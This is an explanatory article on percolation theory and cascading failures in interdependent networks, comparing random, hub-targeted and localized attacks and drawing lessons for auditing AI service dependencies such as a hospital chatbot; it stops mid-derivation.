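# Random versus targeted failure in interdependent networks, and what it means for audits of AI deployments

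## What do random, targeted and localized failure mean?

Network science describes a system as a set of nodes connected by links. One of its oldest problems is how much of a system keeps working after some of its nodes fail, which depends on which nodes fail as well as how many. A network may lose a large share of its nodes at random with little harm, but fall apart when someone deliberately removes a few carefully chosen ones. According to *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), researchers mostly studied one network at a time until about 2010. Since then they have also studied interdependent networks, which are two or more networks where a node in one needs a node in another in order to work. Partial damage can bring some of these systems down completely. An AI service is also a set of parts that depend on one another, often with different owners,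 and an auditor who can examine only some of the parts has to decide which.

### Nodes and links in a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about appointments and medicines. The chatbot depends on a language model, a gateway library, a content filter and a cloud region. An outside company hosts the model, which writes the replies. The gateway library is a software package that carries each request to the model and brings the reply back. The filter checks the reply before the patient sees it. The cloud region is a group of data centres that a provider operates in one area. The chatbot, library and filter all run in that region, and the model runs somewhere else.

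Each of these five parts is a node, and a node's degree is the number of links it has. The links here are dependency links, which means that if one node fails, any node that depends on it fails at once. The chatbot has a dependency link to each of the other four parts, and the library and the filter each have one to the cloud region. If a hospital kept a second model ready for immediate use, its chatbot would have no dependency link to the first model, because losing that model would not stop the chatbot.

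A component's downstream loss is the number of other components that stop working, or that nobody can still trust, when it fails. Lost trust counts because a tampered library may keep running while it alters the chatbot's replies. An outage in the cloud region stops the library, the filter and the chatbot, so the region's downstream loss is three. The model, the library and the filter each have a downstream loss of one, and the chatbot has none. The average over the five is 1.2.

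Connectivity links join nodes within one network, and a node can lose some of them and still work. For example, the cloud provider's regions exchange traffic over several cables, and a region that loses one cable can use another. The provider's regions form one network and the hospital's software forms another. The software needs one of those regions to work, so the two networks are interdependent in the sense above.

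Valdez and colleagues use the same two kinds of link, but in their glossary the failure of either node on a dependency link brings down the other. This difference matters for AI because the chatbot's dependencies run one way. The region can stop the chatbot, but a broken chatbot doesn't harm the region. They also caution that models of this kind show how a system could behave and do not predict what a particular installation will do.

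### The giant component and the percolation threshold

Physicists use percolation theory to calculate whether a damaged network "still works". They delete nodes by a stated rule, along with those nodes' links, and look at the clusters that remain. In a very large network, either every cluster is small or one cluster holds a fraction of all the nodes that does not shrink to zero as the network grows. That cluster is called the giant component ("component" here means a connected cluster, not a part of a software product). Percolation models count only the nodes in the giant component as working.

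This is an assumption about what working means. Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, describe global connection as a "bare-bones requirement" for any system to function. But some systems can work without it. Operators can stop a spreading blackout by splitting a power grid into islands that run separately, and a hospital with a model on its own machines could keep answering patients while cut off from everyone else. Researchers also disagree about how small the largest cluster must become before a real system has failed. Artime and colleagues list common cut-offs ranging from 1% to 80% of the original size.

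The percolation threshold, written p_c, is the fraction of nodes that must remain for a giant component to exist. A higher p_c means a more fragile network, because it reaches the threshold after fewer losses. Some of the founding papers instead define the threshold as the fraction removed, so in those papers a higher threshold means a more robust network.

The standard test case is the Erdős-Rényi network, in which every pair of nodes has the same small probability of a link. *Network Robustness Revisited* (Gross and Barth, 2022) derives this network's threshold in a few lines, using the mean excess degree, q. This is the average number of other links at a node reached by following a random link. If q is above 1, each node reached this way leads to more than one new link on average, and exploration can continue until it covers a finite share of the network. If q is below 1, exploration soon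 runs out of new links. In an Erdős-Rényi network, q equals the average degree, because links lead more often to well-connected nodes and this bias exactly offsets leaving out the link used to arrive. If the average degree is 4, for example, q also starts at 4.

Now remove nodes at random until a fraction p remains. Each surviving node keeps on average a fraction p of its links, since the others led to nodes that have gone, and q falls to 4p. The giant component disappears when 4p = 1, which gives

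p_c = 1/4.

The network therefore fragments only after 75% of its nodes have been removed. In *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, Cohen, Erez and colleagues reach the same threshold by a different argument. Randomly removing nodes from an Erdős-Rényi network leaves a smaller Erdős-Rényi network with a lower average degree, and such a network breaks up when its average degree falls to 1. Simulations with a million nodes by Shao, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Percolation of localized attack on complex networks*, match the formula.

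However, a network can still have a giant component when most of its nodes have failed. The component's size P, as a fraction of the original network, solves the equation P = p(1 − e^(−4P)). With every node in place, P is about 98%. After the random loss of half the nodes, it is about 40%, which is roughly four in five of the surviving nodes. After a loss of 70%, it is about 9%, and more than two thirds of the surviving nodes are outside the giant component and count as failed. At a loss of 75%, P reaches zero. The decline is steep near the end but continuous, whereas coupled networks can drop from a sizeable giant component to none in a single step.

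The value 1/4 also depends on how the network is wired. With the same average degree of 4, p_c is 1/3 if every node has exactly four links to randomly chosen partners, and about 0.59 on a square grid, where every node is linked to its four nearest neighbours. Gross and Barth point out that the rule "q above 1" holds for networks whose links are random once the degrees are fixed, and that it is easy to construct a network with q = 100 and no giant component. Software dependencies are hardly random, so the 75% figure can't be assumed to hold for them.

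### Three ways to lose nodes

In random removal, every node is equally likely to be lost. This is the usual model for accidents and wear. An attacker who removes nodes at random needs no knowledge of the network.

A hub-targeted attack removes the best-connected nodes first, so the attacker needs to know how many links each node has (its degree). *MEDUSA*, a study of the Internet's structure, notes that node degree is not public knowledge and that an attack "by reputation", on the best-known carriers, might be more plausible. But even partial knowledge can make an attack much more effective. *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies* considers a network in which most nodes have few links and a few hubs have very many. Random removal has to take out practically every node to destroy this network, but removing about 25% is enough if the attacker knows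 the top 1% of nodes with a probability of only 0.2.

Removing hubs is a rule of thumb and may not be the most damaging attack. Finding the smallest set of nodes whose loss breaks a network would in principle require trying every combination, and Artime and colleagues calculate that just 50 nodes have about 10^15 combinations. Degree can also mislead in small systems. The hospital's chatbot has four links, more than any other part, but its failure stops nothing else, while the failure of the cloud region, which has three links, stops three other parts. When dependencies run one way, the number of nodes that depend on a node is a better guide to the effect of its failure than its total number of links.

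A localized attack removes a node together with its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on outwards. Shao and colleagues pick a root node at random and sort all the others into shells by their distance from it, counted in links. They remove the root and then each shell in turn, taking the nodes within a shell in random order, until a chosen fraction of the network is gone, which leaves a hole around the root. The attacker needs to know only which nodes are neighbours, and sometimes not even that in advance, because a flood or a computer worm spreads from neighbour to neighbour without a map. *Optimal cost for strengthening or destroying a given network* (2017) distinguishes the three attacks in much the same way. The random attacker has no information, the targeted attacker has some information about the nodes, and the localized attack affects a single region.

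Localized attacks are easy to confuse with random removal because the root node is chosen at random. But the losses that follow are not independent, since each lost node is next to another. An intruder who enters the hospital's systems through the gateway library and moves on to the filter and the chatbot has carried out a localized attack, whether or not anyone planned to start at the library. Some coupled systems are metastable under such attacks, meaning that they survive small damage but collapse once the hole left by the lost nodes exceeds a critical size.

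### The classic result for single networks

The contrast between losing random nodes and losing hubs dates from 2000, when Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, deleted nodes from a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing a random 2.5% of them left the average distance between nodes unchanged. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and the map broke into pieces once about 3% of the nodes had been removed in this order. Most nodes in such a network have few links, so random loss mostly removes nodes that don't hold the network together. Cohen and colleagues then calculated that random breakdown would have to destroy over 99% of the Internet's nodes before the giant component vanished. *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack*, by Cohen, Erez and colleagues, showed that removing a small fraction of hubs destroys networks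 of the same type. In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues worked out a case in which removing the best-connected 1% is enough. They also settled a dispute over whether such networks should be called fragile. In their case an attacker has to remove every node with more than about ten links, but only 1% of nodes have that many.

Later work narrowed the claim, which concerns "scale-free" networks. In these, the share of nodes with k links falls off as a power of k, which allows a few very large hubs. *Scale-free networks are rare* (2018) examined nearly 1,000 real data sets and found few that fitted this description. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, replied that such networks are much more common if the definition allows for noise and deviations from a perfect power law. That dispute matters less to an auditor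 than an objection in *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, which compares four networks with exactly the same list of degrees (the number of links each node has). Only one of the four relies on its best-connected nodes to hold it together. An auditor can therefore reasonably start looking for the dangerous parts of an AI service among the most-connected ones, but somebody still has to check what depends on each part.

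### Random removal and random sampling

Auditors use the word "random" in a different sense. In random removal, chance decides which parts fail, whereas in a random audit sample, every part has an equal chance of being examined, whether or not any fail. Either can occur without the other. An auditor may pick twenty components at random from a system whose main danger is an intruder targeting the gateway. Another may deliberately pick the gateway to learn how an accidental outage there would affect the service.

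Some tests combine the two. Suppose the hospital's auditor repeatedly picks one of the five parts at random, switches it off and counts what else stops. Over many trials the average will settle near 1.2, and the cloud region, with its loss of three, will come up in about one trial in five. In a system with a thousand parts and one such region, it will come up in about one trial in a thousand, so a short series of tests will probably miss it. A chosen probe, which is a test aimed at the component or group whose failure is expected to do the most harm, would start with the region.

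Switching off parts one at a time also misses failures that occur only when several parts fail together. If the hospital adds a second hosted model as a backup, losing either model alone stops nothing, so every single-part test of the two will pass. Losing both stops the chatbot, and an attacker can cause this by stealing one set of credentials that covers both accounts. Only a joint probe, in which the tester makes several components fail together, would reveal the problem. The central question for anyone who relies on random tests is therefore when a system can pass them and still suffer a large loss from a concentrated compromise.

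## Why can coupled networks collapse after a partial failure?

A single random network loses its giant component gradually. When two networks depend on each other, damage to one can spread to the other and back, and both may collapse after a loss that either would survive alone. The usual illustration is the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. Power stations needed a communication network for control, and that network needed the stations for electricity. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) simulates a cascade from one failed station on a real map of the two systems, assuming that every server depends on the nearest power station. Four servers lose power, three more lose contact with the rest of the communication network, and the stations that depend on those servers shut down. The simulated blackout eventually covers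 more than half of the system.

### How damage passes back and forth

The standard model comes from Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010. It has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes and with random links inside each. Every node in A has one randomly chosen partner in B, and if either partner fails, so does the other. The cascade then runs as follows:

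1. A random fraction of the nodes in A fails, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. Some of the surviving nodes in A no longer have a path to A's giant component. They fail too, and so do their partners.
3. B has now lost nodes. Its links differ from A's, so a different set of nodes loses contact with B's giant component. These fail, along with their partners in A.
4. A breaks up further, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until a round removes nothing.

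The nodes that still work at the end form the mutual giant component. They are connected to one another in A, and their partners are connected to one another in B. The cascade depends on the two networks having different links. If B were an exact copy of A, the cascade would stop after step 2, because any node that lost contact in B would already have lost contact in A.

Suppose A and B are Erdős-Rényi networks with an average degree of 4, and 40% of A's nodes fail at random. According to the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues, the share of nodes still working falls from 60% to 53% when A breaks up, to 43% when B does, and then to 39%, 36% and 34% in the next three rounds. The losses shrink to about 1.5 percentage points a round before growing again. By the twelfth round 22% of the nodes still work, by the fourteenth 11%, and in the fifteenth the giant component disappears. A single network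 with the same initial loss would have kept 53% of its nodes working.

### The threshold for two random networks

*Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading* (Son, Bizhani and colleagues, 2011) showed that the final state can be calculated without following each round. Let p be the fraction of A that survives the initial removal, k the average degree in both networks, and P the fraction of nodes in the mutual giant component. A node belongs to that component if it meets three conditions: it escaped the initial removal, which has probability p; it has at least one link in A to another member; and its partner has at least one link in B to another member's partner.

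In a large Erdős-Rényi network, the number of links from a node to members of the component follows a Poisson distribution with mean kP. The chance of having none is therefore e^(−kP), and the chance of having at least one is 1 − e^(−kP). Multiplying the three probabilities gives

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))².

The equation for a single network is the same without the square. To find the threshold, write y = kP and rearrange:

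kp = y / (1 − e^(−y))².

The right-hand side is very large when y is close to zero and again when y is large, with a minimum in between. If kp is below that minimum, the only solution left is P = 0. Setting the derivative to zero gives e^y = 1 + 2y, so y is about 1.256 and the minimum is about 2.4554. Hence

p_c = 2.4554/k, and P at the threshold is 1.256/k.

The preprint's abstract gives 2.445, but its derivation gives 2.4554. For a single network, the right-hand side is y / (1 − e^(−y)), which falls steadily towards 1 as y goes to zero, so P can fall to zero without a jump.

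With k = 4, the pair collapses after a random loss of about 39% of A, whereas a single network collapses after a loss of 75%. Removing 38% of A leaves 37% of the nodes working. At the threshold, P drops from about 0.31 to zero, so removing 39% leaves no nodes working.

The gap between coupled and single networks narrows as links become denser. *Optimal percolation on multiplex networks* gives the critical losses as 1 − 2.4554/k for a coupled pair and 1 − 1/k for a single network, where k is the average number of links per node. At k = 20, these are 88% and 95%. If k is below 2.4554, the pair has no mutual giant component even before anything fails, whereas a single network has a giant component as long as k is above 1.

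Coupling more networks makes the system collapse after a smaller loss. Gao, Buldyrev and colleagues (2010), in *Robustness of a Network of Networks*, proved that the exponent 2 becomes n for n coupled networks. With k = 4, three networks collapse after a loss of about 23%, four after 12% and five after 4%. Six have no mutual giant component even before any loss.

Those figures assume that the dependencies between networks do not form a loop. If instead A depends on B, B on C and C on A, with random partners at each step, the failure of one node in A spreads through the other networks to a different node in A, which also fails and passes the failure on. Gao and colleagues calculate that in networks of N nodes, about ln N initial failures are enough to stop nearly everything, which is about 14 failures for a million nodes.

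### Why the collapse is sudden

The slow middle of the cascade explains the jump. In *Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks*, Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues (2025) define a failed node's "offspring" as the nodes in its own network that fail one round later because of it. At the threshold, each failure causes one more on average, so the damage neither grows nor dies out quickly. But every failure also thins the network. If the cascade lasts long enough, the average rises above one and the damage grows until nothing is left. An epidemic has no comparable jump because each infection leaves fewer people to infect.

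Whether a finite system at the threshold collapses depends on chance. In simulations by Buldyrev and colleagues with 128,000 nodes, some runs just below the threshold ended with a mutual giant component and others with complete fragmentation. Dilmoney and colleagues found that the probability of collapse depends on k³/N, where k is the number of initial failures and N is the number of nodes, so a network a thousand times larger needs only ten times as many initial failures to have the same risk of collapse. This applies to systems already at the threshold, since small cascades die out well above it.

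*Multilayer network science* (2025) reports that laboratory experiments with coupled superconducting layers confirmed the predicted abrupt transition. Heat connects the layers and serves as the dependency links. The experiments show that the mechanism is physically possible, though two sheets of material are much more uniform than a power grid or a software service.

### Why hubs stop helping

A few large hubs make a single network more robust to random loss, but Buldyrev and colleagues found that they make a coupled pair of networks less robust. A hub in A may depend on a node in B that has only one or two links. A little damage in B is enough to isolate that node, and the hub fails with it. For the same average degree, a network with a few large hubs also has many more nodes with few links.

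At an average degree of 4, a single network in which every node has exactly four links has a threshold of 1/3, which is worse than the 1/4 of an Erdős-Rényi network. The order reverses for coupled pairs, with thresholds of about 0.59 for regular networks and 0.61 for Erdős-Rényi networks. This gap grows with the number of networks. Five coupled regular networks survive a random loss of up to 29% of their nodes, while five Erdős-Rényi networks survive a loss of only up to 4%. Gao and Buldyrev (2011), in *Robustness of a Tree-like Network of Interdependent Networks*, attribute the difference to nodes with a single link, which exist only in the Erdős-Rényi networks.

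All of this depends on partners being matched at random. *Interdependent networks with correlated degrees of mutually dependent nodes* (Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich, 2010) instead gives every node a partner with the same degree, so that hubs depend on hubs. For Erdős-Rényi pairs with an average degree of 3, this lowers p_c from 0.82 to 0.65. Unequal degrees also generally make the networks more robust again. Scale-free pairs with a power-law exponent below 3 become as robust as a single scale-free network and lose their giant component gradually. Buldyrev, Shere and Cwilich think that real hubs are more likely to depend on other hubs, but they offer no measurements. Matching also gives no general protection against deliberate attack. *Network robustness of multiplex networks with interlayer degree correlations* (2013) describes its effect on robustness to attacks against the best-connected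 nodes as "more complicated".

### Partial coupling

In practice, some nodes can work without a partner. For example, a server with an emergency generator keeps running when its power station fails. *Interdependent networks* (Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, 2010) therefore models networks in which only a fraction q of the nodes in each network depend on the other. Lowering q reduces p_c, and below a critical value of q the giant component shrinks gradually instead of vanishing in one step, although failures still pass between the networks.

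The critical value depends on the arrangement. If every node in B depends on A and the two networks have the same average degree, the collapse is abrupt once more than about 21% of A's nodes depend on B. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation of partially interdependent networks under targeted attack*, considered random damage to both networks at once. With an average degree of 4 and equal coupling in both directions, the collapse changes from gradual to abrupt at q = 0.5, so an operator would have to make at least half the nodes independent to avoid a sudden collapse.

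Even this may not hold for networks laid out in space. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) found that two coupled square grids collapse abruptly at any coupling above zero. With full coupling, they fail after a random loss of 17%, compared with 41% for one grid. Son and colleagues, however, write that coupled networks generally have no abrupt transition if they are spatial or resemble each other, and that coupling can even make the decline smoother. They stress that the formulas above hold only for random networks with few short loops. An engineer therefore cannot tell from dependency links alone whether a system will fail suddenly.

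In the model, a cascade also requires damage to travel in both directions. The hospital chatbot depends on the cloud region, which does not depend on it, so a cascade cannot start between them, although the first loss may still be large.

### Attacks on hubs

In *Robustness of interdependent networks under targeted attack*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2010) reused the equations for random initial failures to study attacks that prefer nodes of certain degrees. They made a node's chance of removal proportional to its degree raised to a power α. A positive α makes hubs more likely to be removed, zero makes removal random, and a negative α makes hubs less likely to be removed.

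A targeted attack differs from random failure only in the first step of the cascade, because the later steps follow from the links that remain. Huang and colleagues calculate the degrees of the nodes left in A after the attack. They then construct a substitute network that would end up in the same state if the same number of nodes were removed at random. They solve the random-failure problem for this substitute and B.

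For an Erdős-Rényi network and α = 1, the substitute is another Erdős-Rényi network with a lower average degree, k(1 + ln p / k)². With k = 4, an attacker who chooses nodes in proportion to their degree must remove 59% of a single network to destroy it, compared with 75% if nodes are removed at random. In a coupled pair, removing 32% of A is enough, compared with 39% at random. Targeting hubs reduces the share of nodes the attacker must remove in both cases, but coupling reduces it more in this example.

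Protecting hubs is much less effective when networks are coupled. Huang and colleagues considered scale-free networks with an average degree of 4 and an exponent of 2.8, in which hubs are completely protected and nodes can fail only in order from the lowest degree upwards. The threshold, the fraction of nodes that must survive the initial failure to prevent collapse, is then zero for a single network, so it collapses only when practically every node has failed. For a coupled pair, A and B, the threshold is about 0.46, and losing the 54% of A's nodes with the fewest links destroys both networks. Protecting a hub in A doesn't protect its partner in B, which may have few links.

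Methods for finding the most damaging nodes in a single network can also work poorly on coupled networks. Baxter, Timár and Mendes (2018), in *Targeted Damage to Interdependent Networks*, tested several on a coupled pair of Erdős-Rényi networks with 100,000 nodes each. The best methods for single networks concentrate on breaking loops, since what remains then falls apart easily. In the coupled pair, they did worse than removing the nodes with the most links in total. A node with ten links in A and one in B fails when it loses its link in B, so Baxter and colleagues got better results by favouring nodes whose neighbours had few other links in one of the networks. But when one network was much more fragile than the other, it was best to attack the fragile network alone.

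Targeted attacks do much more damage than random failures in some real networks, but only slightly more in others. In *Deep-learning-aided dismantling of interdependent networks*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to rank nodes by how much their loss would damage a two-layer network, and applied it to nine real data sets. In one test they repeatedly protected the top 1% of nodes and then removed another 1%, either at random or by the program's ranking. They scored robustness by the size of the largest mutually connected component, averaged over the removals. USAir scored 0.419 under random failure and 0.136 under attack. Sanremo2016, a social network, scored 0.211 and 0.182. USAir was much more robust than Sanremo2016 to random failure but less robust to attack, so the random-failure scores alone would not have shown which network was more vulnerable to attack.

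### Attacks on dependent nodes

An attacker might ignore degree and target nodes with dependency links, since removing one also disables its partner immediately. Zhou and Bashan (2019), in *Dependency-based targeted attacks in interdependent networks*, compared this "dependency-first" attack with random removal and with a "dependency-last" attack, which starts with the nodes that have no partner. They used two Erdős-Rényi networks of 300,000 nodes each, with an average degree of 4, and varied the fraction q of nodes with dependency links. All the initial removals were in one network, A.

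Dependency-first was the more damaging choice only under strong coupling. Below q of about 0.79, it took more removals to destroy the network this way than at random. Solving their equations for two values of q gives the share of A that an attacker has to remove before its giant component disappears:

| Fraction of nodes with a partner | Dependency-first | Random | Dependency-last |
|---|---|---|---|
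| 0.6 | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 44% | 45% |

At q = 0.6, the dependency-first attack is no more effective than random removal from a single network. It does more damage than random removal at the start, but it also removes the links through which later damage would spread. Once all the dependent nodes in A are gone, failures in B can't affect A. The dependency-last attack does little immediate harm but leaves a larger share of the remaining nodes with partners, so each later round is worse. A tester who switched off nodes and counted only first-round failures would therefore rank these attacks in the wrong order.

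## How can a localized attack of fixed size destroy a system that survives random losses?

Most of the attacks described so far have to remove a fixed fraction of the nodes, so a network ten times larger takes ten times as many removals to destroy. Some networks laid out in space don't have this protection. In *Localized attacks on spatially embedded networks with dependencies* (2015), Berezin, Bashan and colleagues simulated coupled networks that collapse completely after losing about 300 neighbouring nodes, however large the networks are. The same networks can lose a sizeable fraction of their nodes at random and keep working. They also found essentially the same results in a single network whose nodes depend on one another.

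### Two lattices with short dependencies

The model has two square lattices, A and B, on the same map. Each has 1,000 by 1,000 nodes, and connectivity links join every node to its nearest neighbours. Opposite edges of the map are also joined, so no node sits at a border. As in the earlier models, each node in A has one partner in B, and only nodes in the giant component work. In this model, however, the partner lies at a random place within a distance r of the node, measured in lattice units, where one unit is the gap between adjacent nodes.

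Before the attack, Berezin and colleagues thin the lattices by removing nodes at random and letting the resulting cascade finish. This lowers the average degree from 4 to as little as 2.5. They chose this range because real power grids have an average degree between 2.5 and 3. Any thinned system that still works when the attack begins has therefore already survived a random loss. At an average degree of 2.9, roughly 73% of the sites still hold a working node.

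The attack removes every node within a distance r_h of a randomly chosen point. In the preprint, this hole is in A, and the cascade then passes between the lattices as it does between random networks. Berezin and colleagues vary the size of the hole to find the critical radius, the smallest r_h that destroys the whole system.

### How the hole spreads

The partners of the removed nodes are all either directly beneath the hole or within a distance r of its edge. A node at the edge is more likely to have lost its partner than one further out, so the secondary failures are concentrated there.

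To calculate how much damage they do, take a node in B at a distance ρ from the edge of the hole, and draw a circle of radius r around it. Its partner could have been anywhere in that circle with equal probability. If the hole overlaps an area I of the circle, the node has lost its partner with probability I/πr². The density of surviving nodes at that distance is therefore

p(ρ) = p_s(1 − I/πr²),

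where p_s is the density before the attack. Both versions of the study print the formula without the "1 −", which gives the density of the nodes that lost their partners. Their text describes a density that rises with distance from the hole, and this requires the form above.

If the density near the hole's rim is below about 0.593, the percolation threshold of a single square lattice, the hole is surrounded by a weak ring where the lattice cannot stay connected over long distances. Pieces of the ring can then break off from the giant component, which makes them fail.

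The weak ring must also be wide enough. Even below the threshold, neighbouring nodes form clusters of a typical size, written ξ. If the ring is narrower than ξ, many of these clusters reach across it to the healthy lattice outside and keep working. Berezin and colleagues therefore require

ξ < ρ_c,

where ρ_c is the distance from the edge at which the density is back up to 0.593. The critical radius is the one at which the two are equal. To estimate ξ, they take the average density of the weak ring and multiply it by a factor between 0.85 and 0.89, which allows for further failures inside the ring.

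The size of the hole matters because of its curved edge. The table applies the density formula to r = 15 and an initial density of 0.73, before any further failures:

| Radius of hole | Nodes removed | Share of nodes at the rim that lose their partner | Density at the rim | Width of weak ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 60 | 11% | 0.65 | none |
| 11.4 | about 300 | 35% | 0.47 | about 5.5 |
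| Very large | very many | 50% | 0.37 | about 7.7 |

A small hole covers only a small part of the circle around any node, so most nodes at its rim keep their partners. A large hole has an almost straight edge, which cuts the circle around a rim node in half. When the ring around a hole breaks up, the hole grows, its edge gets straighter and the next weak ring is wider, so a hole that has begun to spread is unlikely to stop. The calculation uses only the density, r and r_h, not the total size of the lattice.

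Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012), in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, had already tested a straight edge. They emptied a strip along one side of A, which halved the density of B at the boundary. If the lattices have no other damage, the density rises from 0.5 at the boundary to 0.593 at a distance of 0.185r. At a density of 0.5, ξ is about 7.6 lattice units, so the front should advance when 0.185r exceeds 7.6, or when r exceeds about 41. In their simulations the limit was about 38. With dependencies longer than this, a straight front can cross two lattices that were intact before the strip was removed.

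### Stable, metastable and unstable systems

Berezin and colleagues found three phases, depending on the average degree and on r. In the stable phase, a hole of any fixed radius stays roughly the same size, provided the system is much larger than the hole. In the unstable phase, the system collapses without an attack, because the thinning alone opens holes that spread. In the metastable phase, which lies between these two, the system survives any hole smaller than the critical radius and collapses after a larger one. Berezin and colleagues compare this phase to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a disturbance creates a large enough ice crystal.

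Their central result is for lattices with an average degree of about 2.9 and r = 15, which are metastable. They measured the smallest number of node removals that caused a collapse in systems of different sizes, with 1,000 runs for each data point. That number stayed at about 300 for localized attacks but grew in proportion to the size of the system for random removal. In a lattice with a million sites, 300 nodes are 0.03% of the total, and in one with a hundred million they would be 0.0003%. Enlarging a metastable system therefore gives it no extra protection against a localized attack, and removing nodes at random does not measure the critical radius.

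The dependency length r has two opposing effects. A larger r spreads the secondary failures over a wider ring, so the critical radius grows roughly in proportion to r. But a larger r also makes the lattices metastable over a wider range of average degrees, including well-connected lattices that would be stable with shorter dependencies. For a given average degree, the critical radius is smallest when r is only just large enough to make the system metastable. When r is very small, there is no metastable phase. When r is unlimited, the secondary failures scatter across the whole network, so a hole of fixed size has a negligible effect.

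When dependencies are short, a hole can spread only in lattices that are already thin. Li and colleagues found that the density below which a straight front can spread rises roughly linearly with the dependency length r, from 0.593 at r = 0 to 1 at r = 38. That gives about 0.75 at r = 15, so two full lattices would have to lose about a quarter of A's nodes before a hole could spread. Berezin and colleagues use the thinning to imitate the sparse wiring of power grids, so in their view a real network could be this vulnerable without earlier damage.

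### Why random losses rarely open a hole

Random removal lowers the density of the lattice by a similar amount everywhere. If each node has a 10% chance of being lost, the chance that a particular group of 300 neighbours all disappear is 1 in 10^300, so losing any such group is practically impossible even if there are a million places where it could be. The partners of the lost nodes are scattered too, and the system keeps working until the density is low throughout.

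Random removal can also create a spreading hole when the system is close to the threshold. Some regions lose more nodes than others by chance, and Li and colleagues put the typical variation in density for a region of size r at √(p(1 − p))/r, where p is the fraction of nodes remaining. At p = 0.73 and r = 15, this is about three percentage points. If the average density is low enough, such a dip lets a local cascade empty the region, and the edge of the hole then spreads across the system.

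This affects how much random loss the lattices can survive. When r is zero, the pair behaves like a single lattice and fails after losing 41% of its nodes. The tolerable loss falls to a minimum of 26% at r = 8, then rises to 32% for dependencies of unlimited length. The 17% given earlier for two fully coupled grids is lower because both networks lost nodes in the initial removal. As the pair loses nodes, it declines gradually if r is below 8, but at r = 8 or above, losing one more can destroy everything. Li and colleagues note that a larger system tends to collapse after losing a slightly smaller fraction of its nodes, because it has more places where a deep dip can occur.

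Xue, Gao and colleagues (2026) followed such a collapse round by round in *The mechanistic origin of branching-driven nucleation in abrupt phase transitions*, using a single lattice of up to 5,000 by 5,000 sites in which each node depends on another node within a distance r. At the threshold with r = 50, the cascade at first removes only between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the nodes in each round. These failures are concentrated in one or a few areas about the size of r, and the giant component hardly shrinks. After about 15 rounds, a hole opens and expands at a speed proportional to r.

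In the random networks of the previous section, each failure at the threshold causes one more on average, which keeps the cascade going. In Xue and colleagues' lattice, the average is well below one during the slow stage, so the cascade would die out if it did not first open a hole. An attacker who removes a group of neighbouring nodes skips this stage by creating a hole directly, in a system still too dense for one to form by chance.

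### Does the attacker need to find a weak spot?

Berezin and colleagues place the hole at random in their simulations, without targeting hubs or nodes with important dependencies. *Dynamics of cascades in spatial interdependent networks* (Gross, Bonamassa and Havlin, 2023) likewise describes the metastable phase as one in which a small attack "anywhere in the system" is enough. Simulations can therefore place the hole at the centre of a lattice without changing the result. The attacker needs to be able to disable everything in one small area.

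Detailed knowledge of a network may even help an attacker less than concentrating the attack in one area. According to *Targeted attacks on interdependent networks*, a summary of research at Bar-Ilan University, localized attacks can do substantially more harm than random attacks of the same size, while the dependency-based attacks described earlier can do less harm than random ones.

The claim that a localized attack can succeed anywhere depends on the lattice being much the same throughout. In less regular networks, the starting point can matter. *Impact of seed node position on network robustness under localized attacks* (Chujyo, Liu and Toriumi, 2026) compared localized attacks from different starting nodes in networks without dependency links. It measured robustness as the average size of the largest connected component over the whole removal process.

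They also gave each starting node an index that measures how quickly an attack from there cuts links. In scale-free networks with 100 nodes, this index had a correlation of −0.91 with robustness, so attacks that cut links faster tended to do more damage. The correlation weakened to −0.57 in networks with 10,000 nodes. The starting node's own number of links barely predicted robustness, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.14. An attacker with a full map of an uneven network could therefore choose a better starting point than a random one, but a list of hubs would not be enough. These experiments don't show how much the critical radius varies from place to place in a metastable system, because the networks had no dependency links.

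### Power grids and overloads

Real infrastructure is less regular than a lattice, so Berezin and colleagues repeated their attacks on a model of the European power grid and on artificial grids designed to resemble real ones. They report the same effects, with details in the supplement, but the main text gives no critical sizes for these grids. Their method for predicting the critical radius is accurate only for thinned lattices.

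These checks suggest that irregular wiring alone doesn't remove the danger. They are weaker evidence about how a real grid would fail, because the model still counts only nodes in the giant component as working, while parts of a real grid can run separately.

A moving front of damage can also form without fixed dependency links. Valdez and colleagues describe a model in which each node carries a load and has some spare capacity. When a node fails, its load shifts to other nodes, which may then fail too. After a localized attack on a network laid out in two dimensions, the overloads spread outwards at a nearly constant speed, and they spread faster when nodes have less spare capacity.

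### Networks with longer connections

In the lattice model, connectivity links are short and dependency links are longer. Vaknin, Danziger and Havlin (2018), in *Spreading of localized attacks in spatial multiplex networks*, make the opposite assumption. They argue that a communication station is more likely to draw power from a nearby power station than from a distant one, while the links within each network can be long. Their system is a multiplex network, in which two separate sets of connectivity links, called layers, join the same nodes. A node works only if it belongs to the giant component of both layers. Most links are short, and the probability of longer ones falls exponentially with a characteristic length ζ.

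This system also has a metastable phase. Over distances of a few times ζ, the two layers resemble a pair of random networks, which collapse after losing a fraction 1 − 2.4554/k of their nodes, where k is the average degree. Vaknin and colleagues treat the area around the hole as such a pair, with a radius of about 9ζ, a figure they obtained by fitting their simulations. The hole must cover the critical fraction of this area, which gives a critical radius of

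r_h = 9ζ√(1 − 2.4554/k).

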